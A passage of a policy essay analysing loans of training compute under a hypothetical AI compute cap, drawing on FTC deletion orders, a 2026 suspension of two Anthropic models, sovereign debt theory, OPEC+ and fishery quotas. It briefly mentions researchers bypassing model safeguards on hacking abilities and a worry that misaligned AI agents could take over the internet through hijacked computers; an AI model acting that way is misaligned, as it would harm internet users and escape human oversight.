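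The early model would have to make algorithmic research 41% faster to cancel the setback entirely. At present, that seems too much to expect from a three-month lead. But if the borrower rolls the loan over, it can use its improved algorithms to build a second and third model before it repays anything.

### Attempts to take capability back

The closest legal precedent is model deletion. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first ordered it in 2019, against Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested Facebook users' data to target political and commercial advertising. According to Wilf-Townsend, the company had to delete the data and any algorithms that came from it "in whole or in part". The FTC later imposed similar terms on Everalbum, a photo storage company, and on WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. The law firm Mintz (2024) also lists Edmodo and Rite Aid.

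The Everalbum case is the most useful here because the company later reported what it had done. Everalbum had trained face recognition models on photos from its app, Ever, and the FTC alleged that it had misled users about this. In 2021 the FTC gave it 90 days to delete the models. In its compliance report the company, by then called Paravision, confirmed that it had submitted sworn statements of deletion on time, and described its face recognition technology as among the highest ranked in the United States and the world. It had trained its current models on public datasets, on images of employees who had given written consent, and on images bought abroad.

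Paravision released a model trained without Ever users' data in September 2020, before the FTC's order, according to Biometric Update. When it closed the app, Paravision credited its accuracy to its strength in deep learning. The company was under investigation and had an interest in saying so, but its later ranking suggests that it had kept most of what it needed. The FTC removed the photos and the models but left the staff, their expertise and the business. The order did not fail on the FTC's own terms, because the FTC wanted to stop a company from profiting from improperly obtained data and had no reason to stop it from building good face recognition.

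Deletion could hurt a compute borrower more, because a cap also limits retraining. A developer that used all 160 units in year 1 and then had to delete the model could not replace it until year 2. By then, with algorithms three times as efficient, an equally capable model would take only about 53 units, and the developer's planned 128-unit run would produce a better one. A deletion order would therefore have most of its effect in the months just after the first run, before the loan is due. If it were imposed for a missed repayment in year 2, it would take away a model that the developer was about to replace.

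Wilf-Townsend also found no statute or regulation specific to model deletion, and no court had yet ruled on it. The FTC's orders dealt with data that companies had allegedly obtained or used unlawfully, whereas a compute loan is lawful when the borrower trains the model. A regulator would therefore probably have to write deletion into the terms of the loan. The regulator would also face Wilf-Townsend's main objection, that deletion can be grossly disproportionate because it destroys a whole model over a small part of its training data. In the loan example, 100 of the 160 units were the developer's own, and there is no way to delete only the part of the model that came from the 60 borrowed units.

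Fines avoid this problem but leave the capability in place. When the FTC fined Google in 2019 over children's data on YouTube, Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, objecting that the fine would not remove the value Google's algorithm had gained from training on the data.

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could take a model away from customers. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The order reportedly followed another company's warning that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it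 disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the reasons for the order and announced that the company's other models would stay available, but did not mention deleting anything.

The withdrawal was brief. On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later, after Anthropic had added safeguards, the department lifted the controls on both models (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*). Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

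Customers lost access to the models for up to 19 days, and Anthropic lost the sales. Anthropic kept the weights, so it could restore the service quickly, and its American staff could apparently go on using the models because the restriction applied to foreigners. Customers also kept the code and text they had already produced. If a regulator did the same to a compute borrower in default, the company would face real commercial pressure but could still use the model to develop the next one. The power also depends on a government willing to use it, so if the regime collapsed, the borrower could switch the service back on.

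### When repayment still buys useful time

A supporter of borrowing could accept all this and still argue that a slower year later has value. Amodei (2026) makes the general case for extra time in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He believes another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if developers used it to advance alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had. The AI Futures Project also values time more when models are highly capable, because haste is then more dangerous and AI systems can help more with safety research.

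On this view, a repaid loan could even be a good exchange, because the developer moves about three months ahead when time is worth less and falls about three months behind later, when time is worth more. Researchers can also study a stronger model earlier, if the developer lets them.

The exchange becomes less attractive once the borrower uses its early model for research. If the advance is 3.1 months and the later delay only 1.9, a month of later delay must be worth at least 1.6 times as much as a month of earlier delay for the exchange to be worthwhile. If there is only an even chance that the regulator will still exist to enforce repayment, that ratio rises to about 3.3.

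The loan's effect also depends on where the dangerous level of capability lies. Suppose it is at 500 units of effective compute. The developer would reach it in year 2 without the loan, but not until year 3 with a repaid loan. That would give safety researchers another year to work, and a government another year to train auditors or pass a law. If the dangerous level is at 150, the loan takes the developer past it in year 1, and repayment cannot give back the year that everyone else expected to have. If it is at 250, the loan does not change the date. A regulator is unlikely to know in advance which case applies.

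In September, Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. A three-month advance would use up between a quarter and half of that time. If the loan fell due after a year, the slowdown would start too late to help.

Weak security is another reason to delay now rather than later. The AI Futures Project concedes that spending longer at lower levels of capability might be better if rivals can easily steal or distil the best models. Borrowing shortens that time and puts a stronger model within rivals' reach sooner. The later delay also helps less if other developers overtake the borrower while it repays, so repayment would achieve more if the borrower were clearly in the lead or if every developer had borrowed and had to repay together.

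The time gained during repayment helps only if someone uses it. Repayment frees the chips that would have done 72 units of training, and the borrower could use them for safety research or to generate data for its next model. The regulator could require safety research as a condition of the loan. But the borrower would still own the chips, and if the regime collapsed halfway through the repayment year, the borrower could start training a larger model on them the same day.

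## Whether a borrower will repay while the regime stands

By the time the debt falls due, the borrower has had its 160-unit model for a year. It keeps the gain from the extra run, G, whether it repays or not, so a self-interested borrower compares only the costs that still lie ahead. If R is the cost of giving up the borrowed amount and i is the interest rate, repayment costs (1 + i)R. If F is the value of everything the borrower would lose by defaulting, including fines, suspended licences and future loans, it repays only if:

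(1 + i)R ≤ F

If the regulator deducts the 72 units on the day of the loan, the borrower has nothing to hand over. It defaults by training with more than the 128 units left in its account.

Suppose each unit of compute in year 2 is worth $10 million in later profit. Repaying the 60 borrowed units would cost the developer $600 million, or $720 million with interest. If it breaks its limit instead, it expects a $300 million fine, a suspended licence that costs it $250 million in sales, and the loss of future borrowing worth $100 million. F is therefore $650 million, and the developer saves $70 million by defaulting. If the fine were $400 million, F would be $750 million and the developer would repay.

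G does not affect that choice, but it does affect who borrows. A developer that expected to gain $700 million from the early run would turn the loan down if it had to repay $720 million, but would accept if it could default at a penalty of $650 million. Weak penalties therefore lead developers to take out loans that were not worth making, as well as to default on good ones.

The penalties must also account for the chance that the borrower escapes them. If the regulator catches only 80% of defaults, the penalties must total $900 million to deter this one. The regulator sets them before anyone knows what a unit will be worth in year 2. If a rival is about to overtake the borrower and each unit is worth $15 million, repayment costs $1.08 billion and the borrower defaults even with penalties of $900 million.

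A fixed penalty can also deter small violations but not large ones. If the penalty is $650 million, the developer would lose money by exceeding the limit by 10 units, which would save it $100 million, but gain by exceeding it by the full 72, which would save $720 million. A penalty for each excess unit avoids this. The fine should also leave the debt in place, because otherwise the regulator is in effect selling extra compute. In the European Union's carbon market, for example, a company pays €100 (adjusted for inflation) for each missing allowance and still owes the allowance.

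### Fear of losing access to credit

Sovereign debt is a useful comparison because a court can rarely force a government to pay. Eaton and Gersovitz studied why governments repay anyway in *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue* (1981) and in a journal article published the same year. In their theory, a country's income varies, so it borrows in bad years and repays in good ones. If it repudiates its debt, lenders refuse it any further credit, and it can no longer borrow to get through bad years. It repays as long as losing credit would be worse than paying. Lenders can work out how much debt would make repudiation the better choice, and refuse to lend more than that. A country with a more volatile income has more to lose from being refused credit, so it can borrow more.

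An AI developer might value future loans for similar reasons, since runs fail and chips arrive late. Suppose a loan like the one in the example gains it $900 million and costs $720 million to repay, a net benefit of $180 million. If the developer expects to want such a loan every year and discounts future money at 20% a year, its access to credit is worth $900 million. This is more than the $720 million it owes, so it repays. If it expects to want a loan only every fourth year, access is worth $225 million and it defaults. It also defaults if it wants a loan every year but looks only five years ahead, since access is then worth about $540 million.

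Bulow and Rogoff (1988; journal version 1989) concluded in *Sovereign Debt* that lenders cannot rely on a poor country's reputation at all, and need legal or other direct sanctions against a government that defaults.

Their argument first supposes that reputation alone keeps a country paying. At some point the payments it still has to make must be worth more than the new loans it can expect. The country can then stop paying, invest the money abroad, and use those savings to buy prepaid insurance that pays out in the bad years when its lenders would have helped. It has the same protection as before and money left over. Lenders can foresee this, so they do not make the loan.

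The argument depends on what a defaulter can do with the resources it keeps. In a compute regime, the nearest equivalent to savings is a banked allowance. If the regulator relied on the borrower to hand over 72 units, the borrower could refuse, bank them, and use them the next time it wanted a larger run. Losing the right to borrow would then hardly matter to it. The regulator can prevent this by deducting the units in advance. A defaulter might still save money and buy allowances from other developers, so the regulator would also have to bar it from the market.

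However, banked compute is a poor way to save when the cap grows quickly. The 72 units are 36% of the allowance in year 2 but only 9% in year 4. Bulow and Rogoff's country can invest at the market rate of return, whereas the developer's reserve halves each year relative to what the developer needs.

The capability lead resembles savings in some ways, because it brings in revenue and can make later research more productive. On the earlier estimate, using the early model for research would make a 128-unit run in year 2 about as effective as a 150-unit run without it, so the borrower gains the equivalent of about 22 units without borrowing them. But the borrower cannot save the lead for a bad year. The lead is worth most immediately, and the 160-unit model will be out of date when a stronger one appears. If a data centre then fails, the borrower cannot use the earlier lead to replace the lost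 compute.

A developer therefore loses more from exclusion than Bulow and Rogoff's country does. The threat of that loss may be enough to make developers that borrow often repay small loans. It is unlikely to stop a developer that sees one exceptional chance to get ahead from defaulting on a large loan, which is the kind of loan a regulator should worry about most.

### Stronger sanctions than a bank has

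In *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, Bulow and Rogoff examined what happens when lenders can impose sanctions. They explained that collateral plays little part because most poor countries held few assets abroad compared with what they owed, and creditors no longer sent armies to collect. Lenders could still disrupt a defaulter's trade and its access to financial markets.

A national AI regulator would start from a stronger position. The developer's offices, data centres and many of its customers may all be within its jurisdiction. It could suspend the licence to sell a model or train a new one, and perhaps stop deliveries of chips. Few banks have that kind of power over a borrower. In June 2026 the US government took two of Anthropic's models off the market with a single export control order.

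Cutting off a developer's chip supply could be the most powerful of these sanctions. If a developer had enough chips for 200 units a year and could get no more, it could not use half of its 400-unit allowance in year 3, a loss nearly three times the debt. The threat would be weaker against a developer that had already stockpiled chips or could train in another country.

But large sanctions, such as suspending a widely used model, also hurt the hospitals, software firms and government departments that rely on it. Bulow and Rogoff noted that few governments had repudiated their debts entirely, but many had repeatedly negotiated to pay less. In their model, countries with large debts negotiate a partial default, and lenders may gain nothing from being able to threaten harsher penalties. A developer that owed a large amount of compute could likewise offer to give up 30 units instead of 72, and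 the regulator might accept this rather than shut the company down.

*Cap and Trade with Imperfect Hedging* (Biais, Hombert and colleagues, 2026) models a carbon market in which contracts can be only partly enforced. At the first date, the government sells some permits, and polluting companies and financial firms trade permits and contracts tied to the future permit price. At the second, everyone learns whether the cap is high or low, the government sells more permits, and each polluter must hold enough to cover its emissions. Anyone who owes money on a contract can default and keep a fraction θ of their assets. Creditors can seize only the remaining 1 − θ, which limits how much a company can credibly promise to pay.

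If a compute regulator could only seize assets, the repayment condition would become (1 + i)R ≤ (1 − θ)A, where A is the value of the borrower's assets. A developer that could keep 70% of its $2 billion in assets (θ = 0.7) would have only $600 million at risk. Each borrowed unit costs $12 million to repay with interest, so the regulator could safely lend it 50 units but not 60. An AI company would probably have a high θ, because much of its value lies in its algorithms and in what its staff know.

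Biais and colleagues found signs of such limits in the European carbon market. Among 966 polluting companies between 2014 and 2020, those with less capital stored fewer permits and bought them later in the year. Permits were also about 0.8% a year cheaper than equivalent contracts for future delivery, which need less money up front. This is indirect evidence about compute loans, because the defaults in the model are on contracts between private parties, and the polluters always have enough permits for the regulator.

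Their advice on setting the cap may apply better to compute. Companies can only partly insure themselves against changes in the cap, so Biais and colleagues recommend that governments adjust it less in response to new evidence of harm than they would if insurance were perfect. A compute regulator with loans outstanding has another reason for caution. A sudden cut makes every remaining unit more valuable, which raises R and may push borrowers into default just when the regulator is most worried about safety.

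### Why a regulator might forgive the debt

All these calculations treat the penalty as certain once the regulator catches the borrower. In practice the regulator has to decide whether to impose it, and its incentives change after it makes the loan.

Before the loan, the regulator wants the borrower to believe it will have to repay, but a year later the stronger model already exists. Repayment would set the borrower back by about three months, but the public would gain little or no time if the borrower's rivals carried on at full speed. The drawbacks would be easier to see, because a leading national company would have to train a smaller model while its foreign competitors did not, and its investors and employees would complain. A government that saw AI mainly as a race with China, as President Trump did in September 2026, would find this hard to defend.

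Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott called this kind of problem time inconsistency in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A policy is time-inconsistent if a government has good reason to announce it and then good reason to abandon it once people have acted. In one of their examples, a government that doesn't want anyone to build on a flood plain announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. But if people build anyway, protecting their houses may become the government's best choice, and people who expect this will build despite the announcement.

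The Hungarian economist János Kornai called a related pattern in socialist economies the soft budget constraint. State-owned companies that made losses could expect the government to rescue them with subsidies, tax relief, easy credit or favourable prices. Because managers expected this help, they paid less attention to costs and asked for more investment than they could use well. Kornai argued that the expectation changes behaviour even in years without a rescue.

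The same expectation would change who asks for a compute loan. Suppose a developer would gain $500 million from training early, and repayment would cost it $720 million. If it were sure the regulator would collect, it would not borrow. If it thought there was a 40% chance of forgiveness, the expected cost would fall to $432 million and it would apply. A regulator that forgave one debt because the circumstances were unusual could therefore expect more applications the next year, many from developers with weaker reasons to borrow.

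Forgiveness is likely in frontier AI because there are only a few leading companies, and governments depend on them for economic growth and military systems. The largest borrower may also be the company the government is least willing to punish. But rivals that never borrowed have a strong interest in seeing the debt collected. They would notice any leniency and might sue the regulator over it.

The standard answer is to give the regulator less discretion. If the ledger deducts the 72 units when it records the loan, repayment happens unless someone intervenes. To forgive the debt, an official would have to raise the developer's limit openly and give reasons. The law could also fix the penalty for each excess unit and require the regulator to impose it. Kydland and Prescott suggested that changes to economic rules might take effect only after a two-year delay. If compute loans last one year,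 a two-year delay would prevent any new rule from rescuing a developer that had already borrowed.

These measures make forgiveness harder, but a determined government could still grant it by raising everyone's allowance or giving the borrower more time. When the cap grows quickly, an extension can amount to forgiveness, because rolling the loan over for a few years removes most of the setback from repaying it. Strict rules also have a drawback, because a developer may be unable to repay for reasons outside its control, such as a fire in a data centre. A rule could allow for this by setting instalments in advance, with enough interest to keep the debt at a constant share of the allowance.

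### How oil producers have repaid excess output

OPEC+, a group of oil-exporting countries that sets production quotas for its members, has one of the best-documented records of this kind of debt. Members that exceed their quotas promise to make up for it with later "compensation cuts", OPEC's term for producing less than their quotas allow.

Argus Media's *Opec+ overproducers update compensation plans* (2025) explains that OPEC calculates what a country owes by adding together each month's excess in barrels a day. A country that produces 100,000 barrels a day above its quota for three months therefore owes 300,000, which it can repay by producing 50,000 a day below its quota for six months.

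In July 2024 Iraq, Kazakhstan and Russia agreed to repay a cumulative 2.284 million barrels a day of overproduction by September 2025, according to S&P Global's *Iraq, Russia and Kazakhstan submit OPEC+ compensation plans* (2024). Iraq had promised to cut an extra 70,000 barrels a day that month and Kazakhstan 18,000, but both missed their targets, according to Interfax's *OPEC Secretariat receives updated compensation plans from Iraq and Kazakhstan* (2024). In December OPEC+ moved the deadline to June 2026 (Interfax, 2024).

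The debts then developed very differently.

| Amount owed, in thousands | First half of 2024 | September 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1,184 | 1,400 | 614 |
| Kazakhstan | 620 | 2,630 | 3,488 |
| Russia | 480 | 311 | Not on the list |
| Total, including other members | 2,284 | 4,779 | 4,333 |

Russia appears to have repaid. It owed 311,000 barrels a day in September 2025, according to TASS's *OPEC+ countries to compensate 4.6 mln bpd of excess oil output*, and 10,000 by November, according to TASS's *OPEC+ to compensate surplus oil production under new schedule*. By December it was no longer submitting compensation plans. Interfax's *OPEC publishes new compensation schedules for four overproducing countries* (2026) shows that Iraq's debt also fell by more than half between September 2025 and February 2026. Argus Media's estimates for November 2025 give some independent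 support for these reductions. They show that the eight countries then adjusting their quotas together produced 90,000 barrels a day less than their target, largely because of compensation and technical limits on production.

Kazakhstan's debt grew more than fivefold. Production surged at the Tengiz oilfield, led by the American company Chevron, after an expansion in January 2025. That April, the energy minister told Reuters (carried by Zawya) that Kazakhstan would put its national interests ahead of those of OPEC+. According to Geopolitical Monitor, the country produced an average of 1.78 million barrels a day in 2025, against a quota of about 1.47 million, and faced no real penalties for the excess.

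Kazakhstan also left most of its repayments until the end of its schedule. Under the September 2025 schedule (Interfax, 2025), it would cut by only 10,000 to 35,000 barrels a day each month until the end of the year. The cuts would then rise from 100,000 barrels a day in January 2026 to 650,000 in June, so about 97% of the total fell in the final six months. By February 2026, the country owed more than two months' worth of its entire quota.

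The group still owed 3.797 million in April 2026, according to TASS's *OPEC+ states to compensate for 3.797 mbd of excess oil production*. That was about a fifth less than in September, after repayments and new excess production. All of it was due by the end of June, but on 7 June the members extended the deadline again, to the end of December 2026, according to TASS's *OPEC+ to compensate for overproduction until end of 2026*. Interfax's *OPEC+ oil production quota to increase by 188,000 bpd in July* (2026) reported that Kazakhstan was still producing well above its quota. The United Arab Emirates, which had owed 193,000 in February, had by then left the group.

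In August the remaining seven countries raised their quotas and presented this as a chance to speed up compensation. They also repeated, in a statement carried by Al Riyadh Daily, that they would repay everything in full. A higher quota makes it easier to produce less than the quota, but only because the country no longer has to cut its actual output as far. Kazakhstan's October quota was 1.628 million barrels a day (Birbayeva, 2026, *OPEC+ Keeps October Oil Output Quotas Unchanged As Focus Shifts To 2027*), about 10% more than in April 2025.

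The status of the debt is unclear as of early December 2026. On 1 November, the seven countries promised "full conformity" with their agreement, but their statement, as reproduced in *OPEC+ Countries Maintain Production Levels* (Lee, 2026), did not mention compensation. *Kazakhstan and Six OPEC+ Countries Reaffirm Commitment to Oil Market Stability* (Birbayeva, 2026) reports that they met again on 29 November without announcing 2027 quotas, and that Kazakhstan denied reports that it was unhappy with an assessment of how much oil it could produce. The group has not formally forgiven the debt, but it has postponed much of it twice.

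War has made the record harder to interpret. At the end of April, Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Kuwait were producing 8.3 million barrels a day less than their quotas allowed because of the conflict in the Middle East. This reduced output by far more than all the compensation plans combined, but it would be odd to call it repayment. A compute regulator could similarly have to decide whether a three-month power outage at a borrower's data centre counts as repayment. Under a ledger with advance deductions, the outage would not reduce the debt unless the developer also gave up its unused allowance.

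OPEC+ is a closer model for a treaty between governments than for a national law, because it cannot fine Kazakhstan or close an oilfield, and its members write their own repayment schedules. A national regulator could enforce repayment more strongly and set the schedules itself. Still, Kazakhstan's position was somewhat like that of a fast-growing AI developer, because it had expensive new capacity that would have sat partly idle during every month of repayment.

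### How fisheries deduct excess catches

Fisheries regulators more often deduct repayment from the next quota. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), through which governments manage tuna and similar species, adopted such a rule for bluefin tuna and North Atlantic swordfish in 1996. If a country exceeds its catch limit in one period, ICCAT reduces its next limit by the full excess. If the country exceeds its limit in two consecutive periods, ICCAT can deduct at least 125% of the excess and, if necessary, recommend restrictions on imports of the country's fish.

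Even with deductions, repayment can take a long time. Ghana exceeded its limits for bigeye tuna between 2006 and 2010, and ICCAT's compliance tables record a plan to repay 337 tonnes a year from 2012 to 2021. The last instalment was due at least eleven years after the excess catch. Similar terms would place little burden on an AI developer. If it repaid its 72 units evenly over ten years while its allowance doubled annually, the final instalment would be less than 0.01% of that year's allowance.

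The European Union has a stricter system. Under its 2009 fisheries control regulation, the deduction from a country's later quota equals the excess catch when the excess is small, but rises to twice the excess when the country has overfished by more than half its quota. In 2010, Spain exceeded its mackerel quota by 19,621 tonnes, or about 80%. The European Commission doubled this to 39,242 tonnes, but softened the penalty by spreading the deductions over 2011 to 2015, with only about a quarter falling in the first two years.

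The same multiplier would be less severe for compute. Suppose the borrower ignored its debt and trained with 200 units in year 2 instead of 128. It would have exceeded its limit by 72 units, or 56%, so the regulator would deduct twice that excess, 144 units, from year 3. But the borrower's allowance would have doubled to 400 units by then, so it could still train with 256. It would lose 36% of its allowance in year 3, the same share that it had refused to give up in year 2. Doubling the deduction would only offset the growth of the allowance. To punish the default, the regulator would need a larger multiplier or a separate penalty.

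Fisheries managers can collect this way because they issue a new quota each year, and a country needs that quota to fish legally. OPEC+ also issues quotas, but relies on each member to produce less than its quota allows. A compute regulator could follow the fisheries model, but that model's main weakness is that officials can deduct only the excess they know about. Just as a skipper can land fish without declaring them, a developer could train on unmonitored chips, and losing part of its allowance gives it a new reason to do so.

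## Borrowing when the regime looks likely to end

A developer can escape its compute debt without breaking any rule if the regime ends before repayment is due.

### The decision to borrow

Let p be the chance that the regime collapses in any one year, and T the number of years until the debt falls due. The regime is still there to collect with probability (1 − p)^T. Ignoring default, and treating future money as worth the same as present money, the developer gains from borrowing if:

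G > (1 − p)^T (1 + i)R

Here i is the interest on the whole loan rather than for each year.

Suppose a developer can borrow compute without interest. An extra run now would gain it $90 million, and giving up the same amount of compute next year would cost it $100 million. If the developer is sure the regime will last, it won't borrow, because it would lose $10 million. If it sees a 20% chance that the regime will collapse within the year, the expected cost of repayment falls to $80 million, so it borrows. The run is still worth $90 million, but next year's allowance is worth less because an allowance has value only while there is a cap.

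The loan breaks even when i = G/((1 − p)^T R) − 1. The developer borrows at any lower rate.

| Yearly chance of collapse | One-year loan | Three-year loan | Five-year loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never borrows | Never borrows | Never borrows |
| 10% | 0% | 23% | 52% |
| 20% | 12.5% | 76% | 175% |
| 50% | 80% | 620% | 2,780% |

The 76% for three years at p = 0.2 equals about 21% a year, compounded. For very long loans the yearly figure approaches 25%, because a 20% yearly chance of collapse has the same effect on the decision as discounting future costs at 25% a year.

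The table holds R at $100 million. If growth in the cap halved R to $50 million, the break-even rate for a one-year loan at p = 0.2 would rise from 12.5% to 125%. Growth in the cap and doubts about its survival therefore both make borrowing more attractive to the developer.

The formula also assumes that the early run is worth the same whether or not the regime survives. The run could be worth more after a collapse if a head start matters in the race that follows, or less because rivals could immediately train larger models. If the gain dropped to $50 million after a collapse, the developer with p = 0.2 would expect to gain $82 million at an expected cost of $80 million, so borrowing would be only barely worthwhile.

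No interest rate deters a developer that is certain the regime will collapse. When p = 1, the right-hand side of the condition is zero for any i, because interest only increases a repayment that the developer never expects to make. At p = 0.99, it would still accept a one-year loan at 8,000% interest.

A fee that the developer pays in cash on the day of the loan works differently, because the developer does not get it back if the regime later collapses. For the one-year loan, a fee of just over $10 million would deter the developer with p = 0.2, and just over $90 million would deter one that was certain of collapse. But the larger fee would also deter developers with good reasons to borrow. One that trusted the regime and expected to gain $150 million would face a total cost of $190 million.

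*Time Horizons and Emissions Trading* (Heijmans and Engström, 2024) models companies in a carbon market that know when the scheme will end. Unused permits are worthless after that date, so if the end moves closer, companies save fewer permits and use them earlier. The model assumes a certain end date and does not allow borrowing, so companies can only use up permits they have saved. An AI developer that can borrow poses a larger risk because it could also use up allowances for future years, and the regime may end before those years arrive.

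They also show that a badly chosen supply rule can make this worse. The European Union reduces its supply of permits when companies have saved many of them. If an earlier end date leads companies to save less, the rule lets more permits into the market. In their most extreme simulation, ending the European scheme in 2035 rather than 2055 raises total emissions by 8,000 million tonnes, or about 85%. Ending it in 2040 adds between 1,250 and 5,500 million tonnes, depending on the interest rate. A supply rule based on the permit price would have the opposite effect, because the price falls when companies stop saving. A compute regulator might be tempted to relax its borrowing limits when developers' reserves run low. If the reserves were low because developers expected the regime to end, the regulator would be offering more credit when repayment was less likely.

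### Who borrows most

Expectations affect how much developers borrow as well as whether they borrow. Suppose the first unit that each of four developers borrows is worth $15 million to it, and each further unit is worth $0.1 million less than the one before. Giving up a unit next year costs $10 million, before interest. Each developer borrows until the next unit is worth no more than its expected cost.

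| Chance of collapse the developer expects | Units borrowed at 20% interest | Units borrowed at 50% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 20% | 54 | 30 |
| 50% | 90 | 75 |
| 100% | 150 | 150 |

The developer that is certain the regime will collapse borrows five times as much as the one that trusts it to last. Raising the interest rate cuts total borrowing by about a fifth, but the whole reduction comes from the other three developers, so the share of the debt owed by the developer certain of collapse rises from 46% to 59%.

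*Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* (Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss, 1981) describes a similar problem for banks. A higher interest rate drives away safe borrowers first, because they expect to pay it. Beyond some point, the bank earns more by limiting how much it lends than by raising the rate again. A limit of 60 units per developer would reduce the two largest loans to 60 units and leave the two smaller ones unchanged. The regulator would not need to know what anyone believes for the limit to work.

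The length of loan a developer requests may indicate how likely it thinks the regime is to collapse. At 20% interest a year, each extra year multiplies the expected repayment by 1.2 × (1 − p), where p is the yearly chance of collapse. A developer that puts p above one in six will want the longest loan available, while one that puts it lower will want to repay early. A company that needs to recover from a failed run should also be content with a short loan. Loan length is a much weaker signal if the cap grows quickly, because every borrower then has reason to delay repayment.

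Developers that expect the regime to end may be wrong. If it survives, the developer that borrowed 150 units owes 180 the next year, leaving only 20 units of its 200-unit allowance for training. The companies that never planned to repay would then have the largest debts, and the regulator would have to choose between stopping almost all their training and forgiving the debts.

### How far this resembles looting

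*Looting* (Akerlof and Romer, 1993) studies a more extreme form of the same incentive. One of its main cases is the collapse in the 1980s of American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which were lenders with government-insured deposits. Akerlof and Romer argue that many owners deliberately took so much money out of their thrifts that the thrifts went bankrupt.

The theory compares V, the true net worth of a company, with M, the most its owners can pay themselves now. If M is less than V, the owners do best by running the company well, but if M is greater, they do better by borrowing enough to pay themselves M and leaving the government with the debts. From then on, future profits are worth nothing to them, because creditors will get the money. They will accept a deal that destroys a lot of value later if it lets them take out slightly more today. The total loss can therefore be far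 larger than the owners' gain.

Economists had mostly explained the crisis as excessive gambling with insured deposits. Akerlof and Romer reply that a gambler would still want good loans, but many thrifts did not check applications or keep proper records. They also describe a 1988 swap in which a Texas thrift, San Jacinto Savings and Loan, gave real estate to its parent company, Southmark, in return for a group of companies that an investment bank valued at $140.6 million. By 1990 those companies were clearly worth less than nothing.

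A developer that is certain the regime will collapse treats its future allowance much as these owners treated their thrifts. In the example above, it borrows until the last unit is worth almost nothing to it, even though repaying that unit would cost $12 million if the regime survived. It would rather use the compute on a poorly planned experiment than save it for a year when it expects no cap.

But most compute borrowers would be closer to gamblers than to looters. Akerlof and Romer assume perfect certainty, so the owners in their model know that they will default. A developer that sees a 20% chance of collapse expects that it will probably have to repay, and repayment will hurt if it has bet on collapse and the regime survives. The comparison with looting fits only when collapse is almost certain.

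A looted thrift fails, but the developer can remain solvent and profitable after the regime ends. The developer also does not need to hide anything, because the regulator approved and recorded the loan, whereas many of the thrift owners relied on misleading accounts and illegal deals. Taxpayers covered the thrifts' losses, but when a regime collapses the public loses something money cannot replace, the slower progress it was promised in exchange for the early run.

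Akerlof and Romer also assume that the government keeps lending on bad terms, and their model does not try to explain why. A private lender would stop, and a compute regulator could too, by closing its lending programme when the regime's future came into doubt. It would have to act early, because developers with good political contacts may see a repeal coming before the regulator does.

### How unpaid debt can shorten the regime's life

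The largest developers can influence p, and debt gives them a reason to. The discussion so far has treated p as something developers can only guess at.

Repeal would save $720 million for the developer that owes 72 units. A lobbying campaign that raised the chance of repeal by ten percentage points would be worth $72 million to it, in addition to anything it would gain from training without a cap. For a rival with no debt, the gain from training without a cap would be the only reason to pay for the campaign.

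Davidson (2026), in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, treats the chip industry as a preview of such pressure, because Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips. The case shows that a company can weaken an AI rule that reduces its sales, but not what a debt would add to that pressure, since Nvidia owed nothing under those controls.

PMR and ICAP's *Emissions trading in practice* (2021), a handbook for governments, warns that emissions caps tend to be too generous when officials set them in the same process as they hand out permits, because raising the total is an easy way to settle companies' disputes over their shares. It recommends separating the two decisions. For the same reason, a compute regulator should probably keep decisions about old debts separate from next year's cap. Otherwise, borrowers could bargain over both at once.

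Unpaid debt can lead to lobbying, which raises p and makes further loans more attractive. The size of this feedback depends on how strongly debt affects politics. Suppose one developer represents the whole industry, with the same needs as the four above and a 20% interest rate. It expects a 10% chance of collapse if there is no debt, and each borrowed unit adds a fixed amount to that chance.

| Added chance of collapse per unit borrowed | Units borrowed in the end | Chance of collapse in the end |
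|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 10% |
| 0.2 percentage points | 55 | 21% |
| 0.5 percentage points | 105 | 62.5% |
| 0.6 percentage points or more | 150 | 100% |

In the second row, the developer first borrows 42 units, which raises the chance of collapse to about 18%. The developer then wants about 52 units, which raises the chance again, and the process settles at 55. In the last row, borrowing keeps rising until collapse is certain. The numbers are invented, but they show that a small increase in the political effect of debt can matter a lot. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points per unit makes collapse certain in a regime that might otherwise have survived. A limit of 40 units would prevent this, since the chance of collapse could not exceed 34% even at 0.6 points per unit.

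Collapse can also depend on what developers expect of one another. In *Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises* (2000), Harold Cole and Timothy Kehoe modeled how lenders' expectations can cause a government to default, an idea they had earlier applied to Mexico's crisis of 1994–95. In their model, a government has to sell new bonds to repay old ones. If lenders expect it to repay, they buy the bonds and it repays, but if they expect a default, they refuse to buy, and the government may then prefer defaulting to raising the whole sum at once.

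This happens only within a range of debt that Cole and Kehoe call the crisis zone. A government with debt below that range would repay even if nobody lent to it, so lenders have no reason to refuse. A government with debt above it would default even if they kept lending. Within the zone, either outcome is possible, and the government has good reason to pay down its debt until it falls below the range.

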